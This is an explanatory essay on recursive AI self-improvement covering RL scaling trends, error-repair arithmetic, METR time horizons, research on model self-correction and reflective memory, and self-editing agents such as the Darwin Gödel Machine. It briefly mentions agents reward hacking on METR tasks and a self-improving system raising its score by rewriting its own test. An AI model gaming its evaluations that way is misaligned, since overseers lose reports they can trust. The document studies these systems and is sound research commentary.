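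Measurements from 2026 don't settle whether every run levels off. Cheng and colleagues report that Meta found steady gains in its Muse Spark model's training scores each time the number of training steps was multiplied by the same factor. Such gains form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the middle of an S-curve looks straight too, so the two patterns are hard to tell apart until late in a run. When Cheng and colleagues extended two of their own runs to nearly twice the compute, the one trained on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming began to flatten. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found a straight line in two video games, where each tenfold increase in compute added between 220 and 240 Elo points, so even without a ceiling, each further gain of that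 size takes ten times as much compute.

Ord expected progress from added computing power to slow once reinforcement learning was no longer cheap. Judging by METR's estimate, overall progress has not slowed, at least at Anthropic. This doesn't refute his cost estimates, because METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with the research. Better training methods and stronger base models can raise the performance ceiling of the next run, while running the same training for longer mostly moves a model closer to its existing ceiling.

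## Correcting errors during long tasks

The argument's third premise is that a model can carry out long tasks, including AI research, if it corrects its mistakes. Whether it finishes depends on how errors accumulate and how many it fixes.

### What repair does to the arithmetic

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. It completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the success rate rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. In general, let ε be the error rate per step, c the share of errors that the agent repairs and n the number of steps. Then

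success rate = (1 − ε(1 − c))^n.

The table uses an error rate of 1% per step.

| Steps | No repair | 90% of errors repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

If an agent has an error rate of ε per step and repairs a fraction c of its errors, it succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69 / (ε(1 − c)) steps. With a 1% error rate, that is 69 steps without repair, about 690 with 90% repair and about 6,900 with 99%. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the task length by ten, just as raising it from zero to 90% does.

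The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, whatever the task. In practice, an agent is much better at some tasks than others. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% per step on half of the tasks and 1.9% on the other half. The average is still 1%, but an agent that doesn't repair its errors now completes 53% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, and 30% of 500-step tasks instead of 0.7%. Nearly all of its successes on 500-step tasks come from the easier half.

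Checks may not be independent either. If two independent checks each catch nine in ten errors, 1% of errors survive both. But an agent that has misread its instructions will probably check its work against the same misreading every time, so further checks would find nothing new.

The formula also assumes that the agent can undo any error it notices. If one error in five is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, an agent that repairs 90% of the other errors completes 76% of 100-step tasks. Even if it repairs all the others, it completes only 82%.

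### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to language models in general with a calculation that assumes errors are never corrected. His slide for a debate at New York University in March 2023 was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. If every token has some small chance of taking the answer off course, the chance that the answer stays on course shrinks exponentially with its length. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time.

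*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) states two assumptions behind this kind of calculation: each step has the same independent chance of success, and the model never corrects itself. The second assumption is false for reasoning models, which can't delete what they have written but can override it later. The chain of thought that reaches 2,733 and then subtracts 315 contains a wrong total but still ends in the right answer. Under LeCun's calculation, accuracy should fall as answers get longer, but R1-Zero's answers became both longer and more accurate during training. His argument still applies to errors the model doesn't notice.

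Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula also gives a reason for optimism. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138, even though a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point. Task length can therefore keep doubling while the gains on short tests shrink.

### Earlier mistakes make later ones likelier

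To test whether accuracy per step stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so that any failure would be one of execution. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

When the models answered without thinking first, all but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the models' accuracy was falling as they went along.

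Accuracy might have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a flawless record, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length explained some of the drop. The more errors they put in the record, the further accuracy fell. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict text, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, length alone barely reduced accuracy, but self-conditioning still did.

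Thinking before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong. Thinking also increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could do only a few when it answered directly, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, could do more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

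The thinking models mostly seem to have ignored the earlier errors rather than corrected them. Their reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers, and the test gave no credit for fixing one. Deleting the earlier turns helped ordinary models in a similar way, but asking ordinary models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. The task is artificial, although Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including one that simulates online shopping.

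Self-conditioning makes early repair more valuable than the formula implies. If an agent can recover from errors, each one it leaves in place raises the risk of another. This added risk doesn't matter if the first error ends the task.

### How METR measures time horizons

Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures their length by the time a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in this way, that it completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times, checks the runs for reward hacking and fits a curve to the results:

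success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

A horizon of five hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and were new to the people METR timed, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace five hours of an experienced employee's work.

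In early 2025 the longest 50% horizon was around 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that, reached about 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 figure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the estimate is uncertain because there are few very long tasks and METR has often had to guess how long they take people. METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took eight hours or more. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

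In November, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, presumably at the 50% level. Faisal gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, about half the seven months METR originally found for the period since 2019.

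The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may also be harder at some lengths than at others. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

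An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, which is tolerable if someone can easily check the result and try again. For unsupervised work the 80% horizon is more informative, and it is much shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview it was about four hours in early 2026, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The 80% horizon is also harder to estimate. METR's curve has only two parameters, so better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January. In March METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

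### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results. If an agent runs the same risk of fatal error in every minute of human task time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

success rate = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life. The constant risk, or "hazard rate", might arise because a task has many steps, each of which could end the attempt. In the earlier formula, only errors that the agent fails to repair count towards this rate.

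The model can be tested by comparing time horizons at different success rates. If it is right, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of nearly four hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

Constant hazard described the 2025 data well but has fared worse since. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts that an analysis by Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve,

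success rate = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale and κ = 1 means a constant hazard. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, which means that success falls more slowly on long tasks than Ord's model predicts. In 2026 Ord accordingly gave up the constant hazard and concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

In real work, agents also seem to do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the half-life model predicts. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the model's constant hazard, doubling the length should square the success rate, which would give only 21% for the longer tasks. The model would also put the 80% horizon at around 50 minutes, but Naam puts it at 16 minutes, even after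 adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if agents don't become more reliable or better at recovering from mistakes as they work, as in the example with error rates of 0.1% and 1.9%. METR gives an example of such a mixture in tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. The model succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

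Zhao proves that no such curve, however precise, can rule out a hazard that rises during each task. Repeated runs are more informative. If the hazard is constant within each task, four runs of a one-hour task should all succeed as often as a single run of a four-hour task, even if some tasks are harder than others. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the ordinary one. One analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found it only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, which would fit a hazard that rises during the task.

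Zhao's analysis of METR's older data rejects a constant or falling average hazard for five leading models, under assumptions the data can't verify. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The apparent rise in hazard could also occur only because human time is a loose measure of difficulty. To settle this, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

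### How much of the rise comes from error correction?

In the formula for success, ε and c appear only as the product ε(1 − c), the rate of unrepaired errors. A horizon can therefore grow tenfold because the model makes a tenth as many errors or because it repairs nine in ten of them. METR's results would be the same in both cases. Broader knowledge, better plans and better scaffolds (the instructions, tools and code around the model) also lengthen the horizon.

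METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. It attributed the increase in the length of tasks agents could complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. This explanation seems plausible, but it leaves the size of each contribution unknown.

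The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 doesn't isolate the effect of error correction, because much of R1's advantage at adding numbers presumably comes from writing down the intermediate totals, which would help even a model that never fixed a mistake. Error correction probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise in time horizons, but nobody seems to have measured its share. Researchers could measure it by planting errors partway through an agent's work and recording how often successive models find and repair them.

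### What longer runs add to the loop

Longer reliable runs matter for recursive self-improvement partly because they supply training data. The data flywheel keeps only successful attempts, and an agent that can't repair its errors rarely completes a long task. With an error rate of 1% per step, it has only a 10% chance of completing a 500-step task even once in 16 attempts. If the agent repairs nine in ten errors, about ten of the 16 attempts succeed. Long tasks then become useful for training, because the next model can learn from complete examples of them.

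Those examples also show how to recover from mistakes, if the developers leave the mistakes in. Cutting them out, as Branwen suggested, may suit short mathematics problems, but for long tasks it might remove what the next model needs to learn. However, training on a whole run makes the model more likely to make the mistakes as well as to correct them.

Working for longer also lets agents do experiments, where they have to write the code, start the experiment, and notice and fix failures. This is one way agents contribute to AI research inside companies. Results are uneven so far. OpenAI reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 35% for launching them.

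### Errors that are hard to repair

An agent can fix only the errors it notices. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. For example, an experiment run on the wrong data can finish without crashing. If 5% of an agent's errors leave no visible sign, it can repair at most 95% of them, so its 50% horizon can be at most 20 times what it would be without repair. It is therefore important how well models find mistakes without outside feedback.

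An agent can make some irreversible actions safer by working on a copy of the files, keeping backups or asking a person before it deletes anything. But it cannot unsend an email or recover the computing time lost when a large training run fails because of a bug, even if it finds the bug the next day.

Even when errors are reversible, late feedback increases the work needed to correct them. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate per step and detects errors only through perfect checks. When a check finds an error, the agent must redo every step since the previous check. With a check every ten steps, a 500-step task takes about 550 steps on average. With a single check at the end, it takes an average of about 152 attempts, or 76,000 steps.

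Programming tests can provide feedback within seconds, but it may take months to see that a research direction was a poor choice. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

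## Reflecting on mistakes

The argument's fourth premise is that a model can direct its own improvement if it diagnoses its failures. People use "self-reflection" to mean at least three abilities that might help with this, and a model can have one without the others.

A model can recheck its work within one chain of thought, as when it goes back to 2,733 and finds the double counting. This makes the current answer more reliable, but it doesn't improve later answers unless the working becomes training data. An agent can also write down a lesson after a failed attempt, such as "subtract the overlap when two sets share members", and read it before the next attempt. These lessons can accumulate across tasks without changing the weights. Finally, a model can report accurately on its own abilities and inner states, which would help it choose what to practise. This self-knowledge is closest to what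 the premise requires, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known example of rechecking comes from *DeepSeek-R1*. A half-trained version of R1-Zero had to add up the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squared twice and arrived at

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0.

Later in its solution, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reflecting on its work. The researchers called this an aha moment for themselves as well.

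The passage is a weak example of insight. After the restart, the model squares both sides again and gets the same equation, and the published passage breaks off before an answer. Treating the equation as a quadratic in a makes the problem easy. It then factorises, and the only valid solution is x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. Nothing in the passage suggests that the model noticed this. The growing use of "wait" also doesn't show that the word helped, because reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including habits that made no difference.

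### How often rechecking changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how reflection affects reasoning models' answers. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five mathematics tests and had another model mark every line that contained a candidate answer. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections did not change the answer, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly under 2%. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

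The 2% figure understates how useful rechecking is, because most first answers were already right. A fairer measure is the share of errors that rechecking removes. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as a detector found its first candidate answer. It scored 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when it was allowed to finish. Continuing removed about a fifth of the errors but produced 43% more text. That reduction is useful, but far below the nine in ten that made long tasks feasible in the earlier calculation. The measure also leaves out slips that a model fixes before it reaches any answer, which may be the more important kind.

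*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought* (2025) reports an even smaller effect. Checking after the first answer led DeepSeek-R1 to correct only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy partway through the reasoning. They trained three small models with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm and collected more than a million attempts at mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o marked the changes of strategy. These appeared in 6.3% of attempts and didn't become more common with training. For the smallest model, attempts with a change were right 2.6% of the time and the others 16.4%.

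That comparison exaggerates the harm, because many of the changes came in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics, 14% of attempts with a change were correct, against 33% of those without. On crosswords, attempts with a change did better, at 20% against 10%, but the difference was not statistically reliable after controlling for the clue. A model that is stuck is also more likely both to change strategy and to fail, so the changes may not have caused the failures. These models were also much weaker than R1-Zero, and the smallest gained only four points in mathematics from its training.

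Reflective passages may be more valuable as training data than as a way of repairing answers. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the solutions with the most reflection raised accuracy by about four points compared with the least. Almost all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Examples of successful correction had no special value, since the trained models turned a wrong candidate into a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time whether all of their training solutions contained such a correction or none did. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it added 7.7 points to the accuracy of first answers and 0.1 to the gain from reflection.

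So when a model trains on its predecessor's reflections, it mainly learns to need them less. This supports the data flywheel but offers little support for the idea that models get better at finding their own mistakes. It also suggests that cutting out the wrong turns, as Branwen proposes, would do little harm on mathematics problems, although these experiments didn't include long agent tasks.

### When a second look makes things worse

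A model that reviews its answers can spoil right ones as well as fix wrong ones. Let a be its accuracy before the review, f the share of wrong answers it fixes and b the share of right answers it spoils. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f,

and the review helps only if

f / b > a / (1 − a).

The more accurate a model already is, the more discriminating its review of its own answers has to be. A model that is right half the time improves if the share of wrong answers it corrects is larger than the share of right answers it spoils. A model that is right 95% of the time has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so it improves only if the first share is more than 19 times the second.

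d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested prompted reviews. They showed their smallest model each of its answers to 500 mathematics problems, added a sentence telling it to reconsider, and had it answer again. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a much better result than for spontaneous changes of strategy. The model fixed 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. As shares, though, these are almost identical: it fixed 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled 23% of its right ones. It gained because it had about twice as many wrong answers as right ones to begin with. At the same rates, a model with an accuracy above about 50% would have lost by reconsidering.

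A 2023 paper that is still the main objection to self-correction, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found something similar in stronger models. Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. They also pointed out that some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule, a model never revises a right answer, so b is zero and every fix raises accuracy.

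Most of the field seems to have accepted the objection. Chen and colleagues report that nearly every new system in their survey bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as the result of running a program, and that papers on unaided correction have become rare. They say this change made the systems less autonomous but more reliable. Unaided review still helps somewhat when a model checks its answer against explicit constraints, such as a word limit, but it works less well for open-ended reasoning.

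### Training a model to correct itself

The models in Huang's experiments had little training in correcting themselves. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that such training helps. Their method, SCoRe, has a model answer a problem, then revise its answer without being told whether it was right. An answer key determines the reward during training, but the finished model revises without one.

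Rewarding only the final answer doesn't work well, because the easiest way for the model to earn the reward is to give its best answer first and then repeat it. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first improves the revision while keeping the initial answer close to what the original model would have written. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the revision corrects a wrong initial answer. On competition mathematics, revising lowered the original Gemini model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by 4.4 points.

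The 2023 result therefore reflected how those models were trained, not a fixed limit of language models. The gain from revision is still modest, and the training required problems with known answers. SCoRe may also explain what Kang and colleagues found. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer equally whether the model reaches it at once or by correcting itself, so it does not specifically train correction. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro accept that training can produce self-correction, but ask whether it changes the reasoning or mostly teaches the language of reflection.

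*Self-Correction Bench*, by Ken Tsui (2025), suggests that many models can correct their own errors but often don't unless prompted. Tsui planted the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen models without reasoning training often corrected an error in the user's text but missed it in their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui suspects that the training data causes the blind spot, since human-written examples rarely contain a mistake followed by its correction, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a model for recovering from its mistakes.

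So R1-Zero's "wait" may have been useful after all, by triggering checks that the base model could already do. But planted errors are probably easier to spot than those a model makes because it misunderstands the problem. The results from Kang and colleagues and from *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought* on reasoning models' own errors are much less encouraging.

### Writing down lessons for the next attempt

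A model can use outside feedback to draw lessons from its failed attempts, which largely avoids Huang's objection. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard version of this method.

1. An agent attempts a task.
2. An evaluator, which may be a simple rule, a set of tests or another model, scores the attempt.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record of it and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead.
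4. The note goes into a memory that holds the last few notes, usually one to three.
5. The agent tries the same task again with the notes in its prompt, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

The method does not change the model's weights. Shinn and colleagues tested it on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato. The evaluator was a simple rule that flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. With notes, the agent solved 130 tasks within 12 rounds, while without them it stopped improving after six or seven. The notes eliminated almost all cases of a common failure in which the agent acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up.

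The researchers tested whether the note itself helps by comparing it with showing the agent its previous attempt. On 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, the notes added another 8 points. This is good evidence that a diagnosis can be more useful than the record of the attempt alone. But the program checked each answer against the correct one and let the agent retry only its failures, so the agent had no chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The agent also retried the same questions, so the test doesn't show whether a lesson from one task helps with another.

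Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ReasoningBank*. Their agent receives a stream of different tasks without the correct answers. Before each task, it retrieves the stored lessons from the most similar earlier tasks. Afterwards, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and extracts several lessons, recording strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. The table shows success rates on WebArena (tasks on realistic websites) and SWE-Bench-Verified (real software problems).

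| Model and test | No memory | With ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, WebArena | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebArena | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebArena | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-Bench-Verified | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-Bench-Verified | 54.0% | 57.4% |

Learning from failures contributed to the gains. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time but, surprisingly, making it more accurate in simulations hardly changed the results until it was perfect. A verifier that poor could ruin a training set for hard problems. A stored lesson probably does less damage because it is only advice, which the agent may not retrieve or follow. The simulated errors were also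 random, and systematic ones might do more harm.

Ouyang and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which memory and computing power reinforce each other. Picking the best of five attempts raised success on the shopping tasks from 39.0% to 42.2% without memory, and from 49.7% to 55.1% when the agent had its memory and compared the five attempts to extract better lessons. However, a gain of five points on one set of tasks is far from compounding growth.

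Memory can also deteriorate as it grows. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that used an earlier method to rewrite all its notes after every task in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. After 60 steps the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes.

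Their method, ACE, avoids such rewrites. One copy of the model does the tasks, a second extracts lessons, and a third turns these into separate entries, each with a count of how often it helped or misled. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the list and removes duplicates. Because all three copies are the same model, the gains can't come from a stronger teacher. ACE outperformed competing methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. On AppWorld, it also worked without being given correct answers, by learning from what happened when the agent's code ran.

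Reflexion, ReasoningBank and ACE improve the notes but leave the procedure for writing them unchanged. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that also revises the procedure. In training, it reached a higher accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many trial runs. This comes closer to recursion because the system gets better at learning. Showing that the gains compound would require evidence that the improved procedure is better at finding the next improvement to itself.

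### Does self-improvement require introspection?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conjecture in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that self-improving systems can keep improving without outside help only above an "introspection threshold", and that below it they stall or degrade. They use "introspection" to mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults, whether or not it has any conscious experience.

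The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build another as complex as itself. His solution was a machine that carries a description of itself. It copies the description, builds a new machine by following it, and gives the copy to the new machine. He thought that below some critical complexity, machines could only build simpler ones.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang apply this to software with Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result from the theory of computation. For any computable procedure f that turns every program into a program, there is a program e such that e and f(e) compute the same function. They choose an f with three parts: simulate a program for at most T steps, evaluate the result, and modify the program accordingly. The theorem then provides a program ω that satisfies

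φ_ω ≃ φ_f(ω),

where φ_ω is the function that ω computes. They interpret ω as a program that examines and revises itself. Taken literally, however, the equation means that the revised program computes the same function as the original, so by their own definition of performance it is no better. A closely related form of the theorem, which gives a program access to its own source code, does support the construction they want.

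They then prove three main results about such programs. A self-examining program can eventually turn itself into any other program. A system that can deliberately edit every part of itself must contain a complete description of itself, unless someone supplies its code from outside. And no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement.

None of these results establishes the threshold. The first concerns what a program can become, and its proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it doesn't show whether the program gets better. The second is the core of the argument, but its proof assumes that a system must write out all its code to change any of it. A program can patch one line of a file without being able to reproduce the rest. The result also excludes systems that can read their own code from a disk. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept this exclusion and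 say that such systems aren't autonomous. But AI agents that change their own code can read it from a disk, and a company that wants faster progress has no reason to forbid this.

AlphaGo Zero is also a problem for the informal version of the claim, that long-lasting improvement requires introspection. It went from random to superhuman play with no description of itself, by learning from games whose winners the rules determined. Defenders of the claim could reply that only the player improved, not the training procedure, and that progress eventually levelled off. Even so, improvement can continue for a long time without introspection if there is a good enough outside check.

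For evidence about current models, the paper reviews other people's experiments, and the results are mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model has some inside knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and changing those signals changed how often the model invented facts. But Siyuan Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no sign that the models' reports about their own grammatical judgements drew on privileged access. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable form of self-knowledge.

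That description seems fair, but it doesn't connect self-knowledge to self-improvement. The paper acknowledges that its theorems don't show that current models fall below the threshold, and it leaves open whether a sharp threshold exists. One could test the connection by measuring whether models that better predict their own failures improve more when they choose their own training problems. The comparison should include a model whose problems come from an outside diagnosis, as in DiagEvo. If outside diagnosis worked as well, a self-improving system could test itself instead of relying on introspection.

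## Systems that edit their own instructions, code or weights

A system can improve itself without introspection by changing one of its parts, testing the result and keeping the change only when it helps. Since 2025 researchers have built several systems that work this way. They are small compared with the efforts inside AI companies, but their developers publish what changed and by how much, so others can study whether one improvement makes the next one easier.

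### The loop and its fixed parts

Most of these systems follow the same steps.

1. Start with one working version of the system.
2. Propose a change to it.
3. Run the changed version on a test.
4. Keep the new version if it scores better or, in some designs, if it still works at all.
5. Choose one of the surviving versions and return to step 2.

Four parts of the system may change.

| Part | Example of a change |
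|---|---|
| Instructions | A rule to check every date against the original document |
| Memory | A note that an earlier fix made the agent too strict |
| Scaffold code | A tool that replaces one line of a file instead of the whole file |
| Weights | Further training on text that the model wrote |

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a "self-edit" as any executable procedure a system uses that is intended to make its future version better at a task, a definition broad enough to cover all four. There are so many possible edits that real systems search only a small part of them.

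People still choose the goal, the test and the budget, and nearly always the rule for deciding which versions to keep. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed outside test. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system would also change the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind, usually with a program producing the scores and people auditing the results. It makes sense to keep the test fixed, because a system that could rewrite it might raise its score by making the test easier.

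### Rewriting the code

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this about a practical AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with an experiment. The system is a coding agent that edits its own code, on the assumption that getting better at programming will also make it better at reprogramming itself.

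The first agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The model's weights never changed. In each round, another model, OpenAI's o1, read the records of the agent's failures and proposed one general improvement, worded as a request to a programmer. The agent then carried out the request by editing its own code. The new version attempted 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code, and the most promising versions went on to 200. Every version that could still edit code joined an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

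The system chose parents from this archive at random, with a probability proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already had. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. Weak versions therefore get an occasional chance. This turned out to matter, because the ancestors of the best agent included two that scored below their own parents.

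After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The best open-source agent designed by people solved 51% of the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible engineering, such as letting the agent replace a passage without rewriting the whole file, or make several attempts and have a model pick the best.

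Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one component missing. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

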